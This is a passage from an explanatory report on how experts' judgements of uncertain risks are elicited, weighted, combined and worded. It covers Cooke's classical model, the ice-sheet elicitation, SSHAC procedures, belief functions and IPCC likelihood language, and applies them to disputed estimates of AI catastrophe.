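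### Experts who hold different models of the world

Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, argued that analysts of climate change should often not combine experts' judgements. Averaging ten people's guesses of an ox's weight cancels some of their errors, because those errors are partly independent. But two scientists who disagree about whether an ice sheet can collapse have different models of the world, and the truth may be close to one of their answers and far from the average. Weighting each view by the share of experts who hold it doesn't solve the problem, because that share is not the probability that the view is correct. Keith proposed running the policy analysis separately with each expert's judgements to see whether the decision changes.

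Suppose a government is considering a safety measure that is worth its cost only if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1%. The worried group's estimate justifies the measure, but the sceptics' doesn't. Both pooled figures justify it too, although the decision depends on which group has the better model. If the threshold were 5%, the linear pool would justify the measure and the logarithmic pool would not, so the analyst's choice of formula would decide the policy. If it were 0.05%, both groups would support the measure and pooling would be unnecessary.

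Keith's argument doesn't remove the need for weights. A government that pays for the measure is acting as if the risk were above 1%, and so as if the worried group had some chance of being right. But the minister can choose that weight openly, after seeing both estimates, instead of having it set by who was invited to a workshop. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, discusses when combining estimates makes sense. Some topics have no experts whose knowledge supports an informed prediction, a more basic problem that Morgan also discusses and that no pooling formula can fix.

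### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Weighting experts equally assumes that they are equally good at judging uncertainty. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method he called the classical model to replace this assumption with a test. The experts answer the questions of interest and a set of seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn but the experts don't know. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) recommends at least 15 seed questions for a workshop with up to 35 questions of interest.

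For every question, each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. An expert asked about a product's sales next year might answer 200, 500 and 900, meaning a 5% chance of sales below 200, a 50% chance below 500, and a 5% chance above 900. These values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers over many questions.

The calibration score measures how well an expert meets that standard. If M is the number of seed questions, sₖ the share of true answers in interval k and pₖ the share that should be there, the analyst calculates

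T = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

T is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten seed questions, an expert whose four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 true answers scores 0.83, the highest score possible. An expert whose intervals contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores about 0.002, because six of the ten answers fell in the two outer intervals, where only one was expected.

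An expert could achieve good calibration with uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards concentrated distributions. On a scale from 0 to 100, answers of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.1, while answers of 30, 50 and 70 score about 0.55. The weight is the product of the two scores, provided that calibration reaches a cutoff α:

wᵢ is proportional to calibrationᵢ × informationᵢ if calibrationᵢ ≥ α, and is zero otherwise

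The analyst divides each product by the total so that the weights add up to one, then uses the weights in a linear pool. The method includes a cutoff so that experts maximise their expected weight in the long run only by stating what they truly believe. The theory requires the cutoff to be positive but doesn't specify its value, so analysts often choose the value that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions.

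Calibration scores can differ by a factor of a million or more within a panel, while information scores usually differ by a factor of two or three, so calibration mostly determines the weights. Quirks in the calibration score therefore matter. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical ranges on ten questions. One of them also got four medians exactly right, but received a calibration score of 0.39, compared with 0.83 for the other. This happened because the formula counts an exact hit as falling in the interval below the median. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into such differences, but the weights still use them and would roughly halve the more accurate expert's influence here.

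### Does performance weighting work?

The test does at least find real weaknesses. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015. Performance weights also beat equal weights in 32 of those 33 studies, but this is weak evidence because the weights were tested on the same questions used to set them.

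Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested whether the advantage of performance weights lasts on new questions. The true values of what experts are asked to estimate are rarely known in time to check, so he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, instead split the seed questions of 13 studies into halves and tested the weights from each half on the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

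Cooke thinks Clemen's test is biased. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. Both experts deserve equal weight, so the pool gives 50%. If one tails is removed from the record, the first expert looks four times as good as the second. The new pool gives tails only a 32% chance and is then tested on the tails that was removed. The same happens whichever toss is removed, so the test always shifts weight towards the expert who did worse on the removed question. The objection is sound, though it doesn't show how large the bias was in Clemen's 14 studies.

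Colson and Cooke's 2017 paper reports the fuller test. For each of the 33 studies, they set the weights on every possible selection of 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 studies, a result with a probability of about 0.001 if the two methods were equally good. On new questions, the performance-weighted pool had about three quarters of the calibration score of the equal-weighted pool and about twice the information. Its combined score was higher because its narrower ranges raised the score more than its poorer calibration lowered it.

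An engineer choosing between two pumps may prefer a narrow range that is right slightly less often, while someone planning for a catastrophe may not. Cooke also invented the method, and testing on 20% of ten seed questions means testing on only two at a time. An earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues, which Colson and Cooke cite, provides evidence somewhat independent of the method's own score. The median of the performance-weighted pool was closer to the truth than the median of the equal-weighted pool in 74% of 75 million test predictions. Many of those predictions reuse the same few hundred questions in different combinations, so they provide weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would.

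### The ice-sheet study

In a prominent use of the classical model, climate scientists in 2018 estimated how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea, because computer models of the ice were too limited to settle the question. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) describes two-day workshops in the United States and Britain with 22 experts, chosen mainly for recent research on the subject. The experts estimated snow accumulation, surface runoff and ice discharge into the sea for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. They made estimates for four dates up to 2300, under warming that levels off at 2 °C or 5 °C.

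The organisers also asked how the processes depend on each other. For example, they asked how likely runoff was to exceed an expert's 95th percentile if Greenland's discharge did. Someone who treats the two as independent would answer 5%, but a common cause such as warmer air could make the probability much higher. Ignoring such links makes extreme totals look too unlikely, and including them raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

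The experts answered 16 seed questions. A seed question from an earlier study of the same kind asked for the average climatic mass balance of Iceland's nine main ice caps in 2009/2010, which a glaciologist can estimate but probably hasn't memorised. Bamber and colleagues left out two participants who had worked from different definitions or baselines. The other 20 had calibration scores ranging from 0.52 to about 0.00000001, and eight of them passed the cutoff of 0.01. The expert with the highest weight had a calibration score of 0.399 and an information score of 1.32, which multiply to 0.53. The products for all eight experts add up to 1.73, so this expert received 30% of the weight. Another expert, who was slightly better calibrated but gave wider ranges, received 28%, and the remaining six shared 42%.

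The cutoff with the best score would have kept only those two experts. Bamber and colleagues chose the lower cutoff to represent more experts, which reduced the score only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.48. For 5 °C of warming, the final estimate was a median contribution of 51 cm by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. For 2 °C, the median was 26 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm.

Comparisons in the paper's supplement show that the precise weights hardly mattered among the eight experts who passed, but excluding experts mattered far more. For those eight, equal weights produced a median of 46 cm and performance weights 43 cm. In a simpler calculation that treated the processes as independent, equal weights for all 20 experts produced a median of 81 cm, while giving weight to only the top two produced 51 cm. All these medians leave out about 8 cm that the final figures add for the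 melting rate of 2000–2010.

An outsider can trace that difference to a published table of scores, which makes the study unusually easy to audit. The separately recruited American and European panels also produced similar medians, at 44 and 42 cm, although two groups from one discipline can share the same mistake. But the choice of formula had already been disputed in the earlier study. Two other researchers proposed a different way of combining its judgements, and Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*.

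### What could serve as seed questions for AI risk?

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions from the experts' own subject to questions from a neighbouring one. They also prefer predictions to past facts, because nobody can have looked up the answer to a prediction. Prediction questions suit AI better than glaciology, because so much happens in AI within months. Organisers could ask experts to predict the best AI model's score on a named test at the end of the year, the length of software task that models will complete half the time, or the number of serious AI incidents in a public database. They could also ask about evaluations that a laboratory has finished but not yet published.

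Seed questions would identify experts whose ranges are too narrow, which would be valuable in a debate where fame tends to determine whose estimate gets quoted. They would also suit medium-term disputes, such as how much AI will speed up AI research by 2030, because they and the target question would be about the same kind of quantity.

When the target question is about catastrophe itself, the classical model's assumption that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target may not hold. Hanea and Nane find no reason to expect this when the tasks differ in kind, and cite studies in which experts who were better at judging single quantities were worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. An expert might predict test scores very well but have a poor understanding of whether a highly capable system would resist human control. Sceptics and worried experts could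 give identical answers to every seed question about capabilities, because much of their dispute is about what those capabilities would lead to.

The model in its usual form also requires experts to give percentiles for a quantity, whereas a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. A version for yes-or-no events exists, but it has seldom been tried and requires many more seed questions. Organisers could turn the event into a quantity by asking how many people AI will kill by 2100. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% would then have a 95th percentile in the billions. For someone who puts it at 0.12%, extinction lies far beyond the 95th percentile, so the three percentiles they give could not show whether they think the risk is 0.12% or 0.0001%. Seed questions test the middle and near edges of an expert's distribution, but the experts disagree about how much probability belongs at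 the far end.

### Separating advocates from evaluators

Nuclear regulators have faced a similar problem with earthquake estimates. In the 1980s, two large studies of the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States reached very different results for some sites. Government agencies and the power industry set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better process. In 1997, it concluded that the main pitfalls in such studies were procedural rather than technical. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* describes the current version of the process.

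The process gives people distinct roles. Proponents argue for a particular model, such as a theory of how shaking weakens with distance from a fault. Resource experts supply data without taking sides. Evaluators question both groups, compare the models with the evidence, and must set aside any of their own models that they would normally defend. A separate peer review panel follows the study from the start and can object while there is still time to change it.

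In the more demanding studies, a first workshop reviews the data and a second has the proponents of rival models challenge each other. The evaluators then build a preliminary distribution, and a third workshop examines which parts of it matter most for the result. They aim to represent the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations, meaning the best-supported values, the bulk of the distribution around them, and the more extreme values that a competent specialist could defend. Participants don't have to agree, and proponents can keep their original opinions, but the evaluators must show how they treated those opinions.

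The result is usually a logic tree, in which each branch is a model with a weight and written reasons for that weight. For the 2023 dispute, evaluators might give 70% weight to models of gradual, correctable progress that put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12%, and 30% to models in which control fails quickly that put it at 20%. The weighted average would be 6.1%, but readers would also see the two branches. A reader who would give the second branch only 10% could recalculate the average and get 2.1%.

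Giving each model an explicit weight would make the combined estimate easier to audit and let people dispute particular weights rather than only the total. The weights could still be wrong. Seismologists have records of past earthquakes that count against some models, but evaluators of AI risk would have much less evidence to test theirs against. Evaluators would also be hard to recruit, because most people who know the subject well enough have already taken a public position. Using evaluators from both camps would help, provided that they could write a fair case for models they reject.

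### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

All these methods still produce a probability, which combines what an expert knows with what the expert doesn't. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, May 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes recording the two separately.

Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance. He illustrates this with a six-sided die of which someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At least two sides don't, so the plausibility is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

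Lohn represents an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to one. Belief in catastrophe is C, and plausibility is C + I. He converts a triplet to a probability by leaving out ignorance and calculating C/(C + N). An estimate of 25% could come from [0.25, 0.75, 0], an expert who claims to know all that matters, or from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], an expert who knows almost nothing and leans three to one against catastrophe.

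He applies this to estimates of 0.1% and 25%, another pair of figures from the 2023 project. Suppose the sceptics' triplet is [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], which gives a probability of 0.0005/0.5, or 0.1%, and the worried group's is [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], which gives 0.0005/0.002, or 25%. The probabilities differ by a factor of 250, although both groups have the same belief in catastrophe (0.0005). They disagree about the evidence against it and about how much is unknown. The plausibility of catastrophe is about 0.50 for the sceptics and 0.9985 for the worried group.

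This is only a mathematical possibility. Lohn acknowledges that the groups' arguments suggest their beliefs differed too. The numbers also depend on his conversion rule. Under another common rule, which splits ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, equal belief is still compatible with 0.1% and 25%, but the triplets become [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] and [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499]. The sceptics' ignorance falls from 50% to 0.1%. Nobody can work out from a probability how much an expert claims to know, so researchers would have to ask in their surveys.

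### Combining belief without hiding conflict

Lohn also shows how to combine the estimates of two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both assign the rest of their certainty to no catastrophe, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the matching parts gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The cross terms, 0.15 × 0.8 and 0.85 × 0.2, add up to a conflict of 0.29.

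Dempster's rule discards the conflict of 0.29 and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29. Belief becomes 0.03/0.71, or 0.042, and plausibility is the same because no ignorance remains. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. Lohn repeats the calculation, first treating the remainder as ignorance and then treating each expert as only 30% reliable.

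| What the experts' remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
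| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

The same two opinions thus produce a belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32. Dempster's rule gives 0.042, well below both experts' original figures, because it treats the experts as independent witnesses, each with separate evidence that catastrophe is unlikely, so their doubts reinforce each other. Applied in the same way to the two groups' estimates of 0.12% and 20%, it gives 0.03%, a quarter of the sceptics' estimate, which would be absurd if both groups had read the same documents.

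Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who share their evidence, but he misdescribes one of its advantages, external Bayesianity. This property means that pooling and updating on shared evidence can happen in either order. Lohn defines it as meaning that the order in which analysts combine the experts doesn't matter. That order can matter in a logarithmic pool. If analysts pool A and B equally and then pool the result equally with C, C gets half the weight, but if they start with A and C, B gets half. In the comparison Lohn uses to show that plain averaging fails, averaging gives the same answer both ways.

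Dempster's rule can also go badly wrong when experts disagree strongly. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so the rule gives it 100%. Defenders of the rule reply that no doctor should claim to be perfectly reliable. If each has a 10% chance of being unreliable, the rule gives meningitis and concussion about 47% each and the tumour about 1%. Yager's rule avoids the false certainty by assigning nearly all the belief to ignorance, but with three or more experts its result can depend on the order in which the analyst combines their estimates.

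Lohn calls such strange and varied outcomes an important shortcoming and says that no rule is always preferable. He also accepts that numbers for belief, like probabilities, are an attempt to measure the unknowable, and that they may be less accurate because analysts have had less practice with them. He argues for them on the grounds that they communicate more.

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability of a catastrophe, then ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This doesn't require a rule for combining estimates. In the 2023 project, the worried group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were very useful. Lohn takes this as a sign that the groups handled ignorance differently, but the project had no question that measured the size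 of the difference.

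## How does the IPCC put uncertainty and disagreement into words?

Lohn's idea of reporting the strength of the evidence alongside the probability has an older counterpart in climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research for 195 governments. Its reports use one set of terms, such as "high confidence", for how well supported a finding is and another, such as "likely", for how probable an outcome is. Both sets are calibrated language, which means that each term has a fixed definition.

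*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) is a four-page set of rules for describing uncertainty and disagreement. Teams of physicists, ecologists and economists had previously used the same terms in different ways, and the rules were meant to give each term one meaning across all the teams.

### Rating the evidence before choosing a word

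Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion, so fifty papers that rely on one computer model may deserve a lower rating than five that use different methods. They then rate agreement as low, medium or high. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which members of a steering committee wrote for a workshop on assessment methods, describes this as agreement in the literature, so authors who all hold the same view could still report low agreement.

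IPCC authors use these two ratings to assign one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence should rise with both ratings, but there is no formula, so findings with the same ratings can receive different levels. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, they should give a confidence level or a probability. If only one rating is at the top, they do so when they can. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only the two ratings. For the other three of the nine possible combinations, including medium evidence with medium agreement, they have to use their own judgement.

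The IPCC expresses probabilities on a likelihood scale, which is separate from its confidence levels. In the 2007 assessment, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, but Mastrandrea and colleagues dropped such numbers and warned IPCC authors against reading confidence levels as probabilities.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
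| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors can use three extra terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100%. They should not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that nobody knows. When they have enough information, they should preferably give a numerical range or a full probability distribution instead of these terms.

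How precisely authors can state a finding depends on what they know. If a quantity is ambiguous, or scientists understand the processes behind it poorly, authors should give only the ratings for evidence and agreement and explain what the quantity depends on. If they know the direction of a change, or its order of magnitude, they can add a confidence level. If they can defend a range, they should, where possible, say how probable it is. They should give a likelihood for an event only when their confidence is high or very high, and can then leave the confidence level out. When they know the most, they give a full probability distribution, including its tails. The probabilities can come from statistics, models or expert elicitation.

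Whatever terms they choose, the authors must write a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that explains how they got from the evidence to the wording. It can cover the standards of evidence they applied, how they reconciled conflicting studies, and the assumptions the finding depends on. Each main statement in an IPCC summary ends with the numbers of the chapter sections that support it, so a reader who doubts a "very likely" can look up the reasoning and the studies behind it.

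### One finding, from evidence to wording

The Atlantic overturning circulation is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. In 2007, the IPCC judged a large abrupt transition in the circulation very unlikely during the twenty-first century. In 2021, it made three judgements about the same currents.

The IPCC had climate models, physical theory, reconstructions of ancient climates, and direct measurements of the circulation that began only in 2004. The models agree that the circulation weakens as the planet warms, and theory explains why. The IPCC therefore called a decline over the century "very likely" and had high confidence in that judgment. It had only low confidence in the size of the decline, because the models differ widely on how much the circulation will weaken. This is the case on the ladder where the direction of a change is clear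 but its size is not.

A collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation was harder to assess. Standard projections pointed to a gradual decline, but they largely left out meltwater from Greenland, and the models may overstate the circulation's stability. The IPCC concluded with medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100.

Between the two reports, the IPCC changed its wording about a collapse from a likelihood to a confidence level. The newer wording reflects the weakness of the models more openly, but it is harder to use. A reader of the 2007 report could infer a probability below 10%, while "medium confidence" that a collapse will not happen has no number attached. Readers can tell from the two statements that the IPCC trusts the evidence less, but not whether it thinks a collapse has become more probable.

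### Confidence in vague claims

Mastrandrea and colleagues were partly responding to a 2010 review by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies. The United Nations and the IPCC had asked for the review after critics found errors in the 2007 assessment, including a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The Council objected that the assessment's summary on climate impacts expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence and in others that were too vague to test.

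That summary stated with very high confidence, for example, that some future impacts of climate change would harm nearly all European regions and challenge many economic sectors. It is hard to imagine what evidence could refute that claim. An AI report could give the same rating to a prediction that AI will create security problems in some countries. The Council wanted authors to state probabilities only for well-defined outcomes and to explain where the probabilities came from.

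Under the 2010 rules, authors should make findings specific enough to be meaningful, but this is advice, and they still have an incentive to be vague. A team can be very confident that the sea will rise and much less confident that it will rise by 63 to 101 cm. If its members disagree about the range, the easiest way to reach high confidence is to publish only that the sea will rise.

Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes that the distinctions between the ratings of evidence and agreement, the confidence levels and the likelihood terms remain unclear, and that critics found IPCC authors applying them inconsistently in the fifth assessment. If a finding is rated "likely (medium confidence)", for instance, a planner can't tell whether to treat it as a 66% chance or allow for the 66% being wrong. Helgeson and others proposed a mathematical model of how confidence and likelihood relate,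 but *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC could not apply the model coherently and that adopting it might mislead readers.

The IPCC had not replaced its 2010 guidance by the time of its February 2026 workshop. The workshop's background material cites that guidance as the basis for confidence statements in the seventh assessment, which is now under way. The workshop aimed partly to recommend how systematic reviews, which search and weigh a body of studies by a stated procedure, could strengthen the treatment of uncertainty. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), including Mastrandrea, propose basing confidence statements on such reviews, with interim steps for topics that don't have them. But IPCC (2026) scheduled the expert review of the first draft on climate physics for 10 August to 2 October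 2026, so any later revision of the guidance would come after authors had drafted much of their wording.

### Who chooses the words, and who can object

Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the elected leaders of each working group make the selection, usually from five or six nominees for each place. According to the IPCC's background material, the seventh assessment has 664 authors and review editors, with 10 to 20 authors per chapter. A report takes three to four years. The authors circulate a rough draft among themselves, then send a first formal draft to outside experts and a second to both experts and governments. Governments then comment on the final draft of the summary before they meet to approve it.

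Chapter authors must accept each comment from outside reviewers or state why they don't. Two or three review editors per chapter check that the authors have considered the comments, and advise on contentious issues. Once governments accept the report, the IPCC publishes all the comments and responses. For the sixth assessment's report on cutting emissions, experts submitted 22,000 comments in one round, and experts and governments submitted 32,000 in the next.

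At the final meeting, governments negotiate the Summary for Policymakers line by line, and almost always reach consensus. They accept the underlying report as a whole, although the authors may adjust it slightly to match the approved summary, a step called "trickle-back". Because governments have approved every line, they find it harder to disown the findings later. But the process also lets them bargain over what most readers will see. When they negotiated the 2014 summary on mitigation, they cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, though the charts stayed in the full report.

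This process leaves an unusually good record of evidence and objections. An outsider can trace a statement to its chapter and sources, then search the comments to see whether anyone challenged it and how the authors replied. The record of who disagreed is much less complete. "Medium agreement" could describe ten studies that find the same effect in different sizes, or a field split between two schools that each think the other's method is invalid. IPCC procedures ask authors to describe rival views that have significant support, so the chapter may explain which it is. A minister who reads only the summary sees the same phrase, or just a confidence level, in both cases. The phrase doesn't identify the two schools or what evidence would make either of them reconsider.

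Disagreement among the authors themselves is even harder to see. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, much as Delphi panels can. They suggest that each author write down their own assessment of the uncertainty before the discussion starts, but they don't ask teams to publish those assessments. If teams published them, readers could tell whether "medium confidence" came from twelve authors who all chose medium or from six who chose high and six who chose low. Readers could also see how much the discussion had changed the authors' views. This would take little extra work, since careful teams should already have the notes.

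### What readers think the words mean

Readers also have to understand the words as the authors intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether they do, using 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each read 13 sentences based on the 2007 report and estimated the probability the authors had in mind. One group saw only the words. A second could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Of the other two groups, one saw the IPCC's full numerical range beside the term in each sentence, and the other saw a narrower range.

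People interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. A quarter of those who saw no numbers in the sentences took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, although the IPCC means at least 90%. Access to the table helped only slightly. Printing numbers in the sentences reduced the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%.

Budescu later ran a much larger study in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. One group read eight IPCC sentences with the table of definitions, while the other always saw the numbers next to the words (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 27% of the first group and 40% of the second understood the terms as the IPCC intended.

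| Term and IPCC range | Illinois: median reading without numbers | Illinois: median reading with numbers | 24 countries: share within the IPCC range, words and table | 24 countries: share within the IPCC range, numbers beside words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (over 90%) | 86% | 90% | 19% | 37% |
| Likely (over 66%) | 67% | 70% | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely (under 33%) | 33% | 24% | 37% | 43% |
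| Very unlikely (under 10%) | 33% | 17% | 16% | 32% |

Without numbers, the median Illinois reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability (last two rows), which is the most worrying result for anyone writing about rare disasters. The test itself may have caused some of the confusion, because Budescu and colleagues reworded four sentences to balance the design and left three with double negatives. But they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so the double negatives are probably not the main cause.

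Numbers help in every row, yet most people in the larger study still missed the IPCC's range when it was printed for them. Budescu told Verma and colleagues that participants may have let their own opinions about the climate affect their answers, even though they were asked only what the authors meant. In the Illinois study, readers who saw narrower ranges also gave narrower ranges of their own, so an author who knows more than "likely" conveys could usefully write "likely (80–90%)".

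Budescu also recommends changing the definitions to match ordinary usage and removing the overlaps, so that "likely" might mean 60% to 85%. When he and his colleagues derived new cut-offs from American answers and applied them to British and Australian answers, about 40% fell within the right range, compared with 26% under the IPCC's definitions. Part of that gain comes from widening "very unlikely", which lets more answers count as correct. New definitions would also make it harder to compare a future "likely" with one from 2013, a problem that printing the numbers avoids.

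IPCC authors have disagreed about whether the IPCC should consider changing its uncertainty terms. Shreekant Gupta, who coordinated a chapter on risk and uncertainty, told Verma and colleagues that the IPCC should consider the study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary, saw no need for change because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing terms and raised no serious objection. Officials who negotiate a summary line by line may well understand it, but that is weak evidence that other readers do.

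### The missing ice

In 2007, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, depending on emissions. The range left out future rapid changes in ice flow, which occur when glaciers speed up and discharge more ice into the sea, because the IPCC had found no adequate basis in the literature for estimating them. It disclosed the omission in the summary and warned that larger rises were possible, but the range is much easier to quote than the caveat.

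Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues criticised this in *The limits of consensus*, published in *Science* the same year. They argued that the push for consensus had directed attention to the numbers authors could agree on and away from the uncertainty that mattered most for coasts. Budescu and colleagues cite the article's suggestion that future assessments say more about structural uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether the models contain the right processes and connect them correctly. The ice-sheet case supports this suggestion. Scientists could not agree on ice flow, which should have made the range wider, but the authors left the process out, so the published range was narrower than their collective knowledge justified.

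The 2010 guidance encouraged authors to report the tails of distributions and to reserve low-confidence findings for matters of major concern. The IPCC corrected its sea-level projections in stages. In 2013, it included some rapid ice flow in its range and added, with medium confidence, that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet would contribute no more than several tenths of a metre this century. In 2021, it gave a likely rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100 under very high emissions, and stated separately, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out. Those higher projections drew partly on weighted judgements that Bamber and colleagues had collected from ice-sheet experts.

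Keeping the two statements separate lets the IPCC base the likely range on processes that scientists understand reasonably well, while still telling a city that is planning a flood barrier about the worse case. "Low confidence" means that the evidence is thin or that experts disagree about it, but the city could easily misread it as "improbable" and may then ignore the worse case for the wrong reason.

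"Unlikely" can mislead similarly. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants. People who read that an outcome was "unlikely" inferred less scientific consensus than people who read that it had "a small probability". Euronews (2025) gives large rises in sea level as an example of an outcome the IPCC calls "unlikely". Juanchich notes that people also say "unlikely" in conversation when they doubt what they have heard. If experts all agreed that a disaster had a 5% chance and called it "unlikely", a reader could think they were disputing it.

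### "Unlikely" and the risk from AI

Some AI assessments are modelled on the IPCC, but its likelihood scale is badly suited to the 2023 dispute over AI. The sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20% both fall between 0 and 33%, the range the scale calls "unlikely". Both groups could therefore sign a statement that an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 is "unlikely", and readers would not learn that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 170.

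Separate statements would be better, because the sceptics could write "exceptionally unlikely" and the worried group could not. But the scale has no finer term below 1%, so an expert who put the risk at one in a thousand would use the same words as one who put it at one in a million. This hardly matters for most climate findings, but a government might reasonably spend a great deal to reduce a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction and nothing on a one-in-a-million risk. Readers may also misunderstand "exceptionally unlikely", which neither of Budescu's studies tested. Mastrandrea and colleagues note evidence that people interpret likelihood words differently depending on how serious the consequences seem, so readers may take a phrase tested on heatwaves to mean something else when it is about human survival. Any AI report that uses these words should print the numbers beside them.

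Under the IPCC's rules, however, a mixed panel probably should not use the likelihood scale for this question. The panel would need high confidence in a probability to use the scale, and the two groups disagree about the causal models that any probability would have to come from. It would have to write "limited evidence, low agreement", which is accurate but nearly useless to a minister on its own. But the same rule requires authors to explain the governing factors and key indicators, so the panel could add each group's estimate and list the developments that each group expects to see first.

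The advice on conditional findings would help too. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that when one finding depends on another, authors consider rating the cause and the effect separately, especially if the effect would be severe. A panel might agree with high confidence that an AI system far more capable than people and beyond their control would be extremely dangerous, but disagree completely about whether anyone will build one. A single rating for "catastrophe" would hide that agreement. With two ratings, readers could see that the dispute was about the cause, and researchers could focus on how capable systems are becoming and how well people can control them.

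## How do international AI assessments report disagreement?

AI has no exact counterpart to the IPCC, but three international groups now publish scientific assessments of it for governments. Governments started the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England. The United Nations set up a scientific panel in 2025, and a conference in Singapore produces a statement of research priorities. All three groups write in ordinary prose instead of using scales for confidence and likelihood as the IPCC does, and they differ widely in how much they report about where experts disagree.

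The three assessments also overlap. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee. The UN panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly, and the Singapore document draws research proposals from it, so a claim that appears in all three has not been independently confirmed three times.

### Who answers for the text

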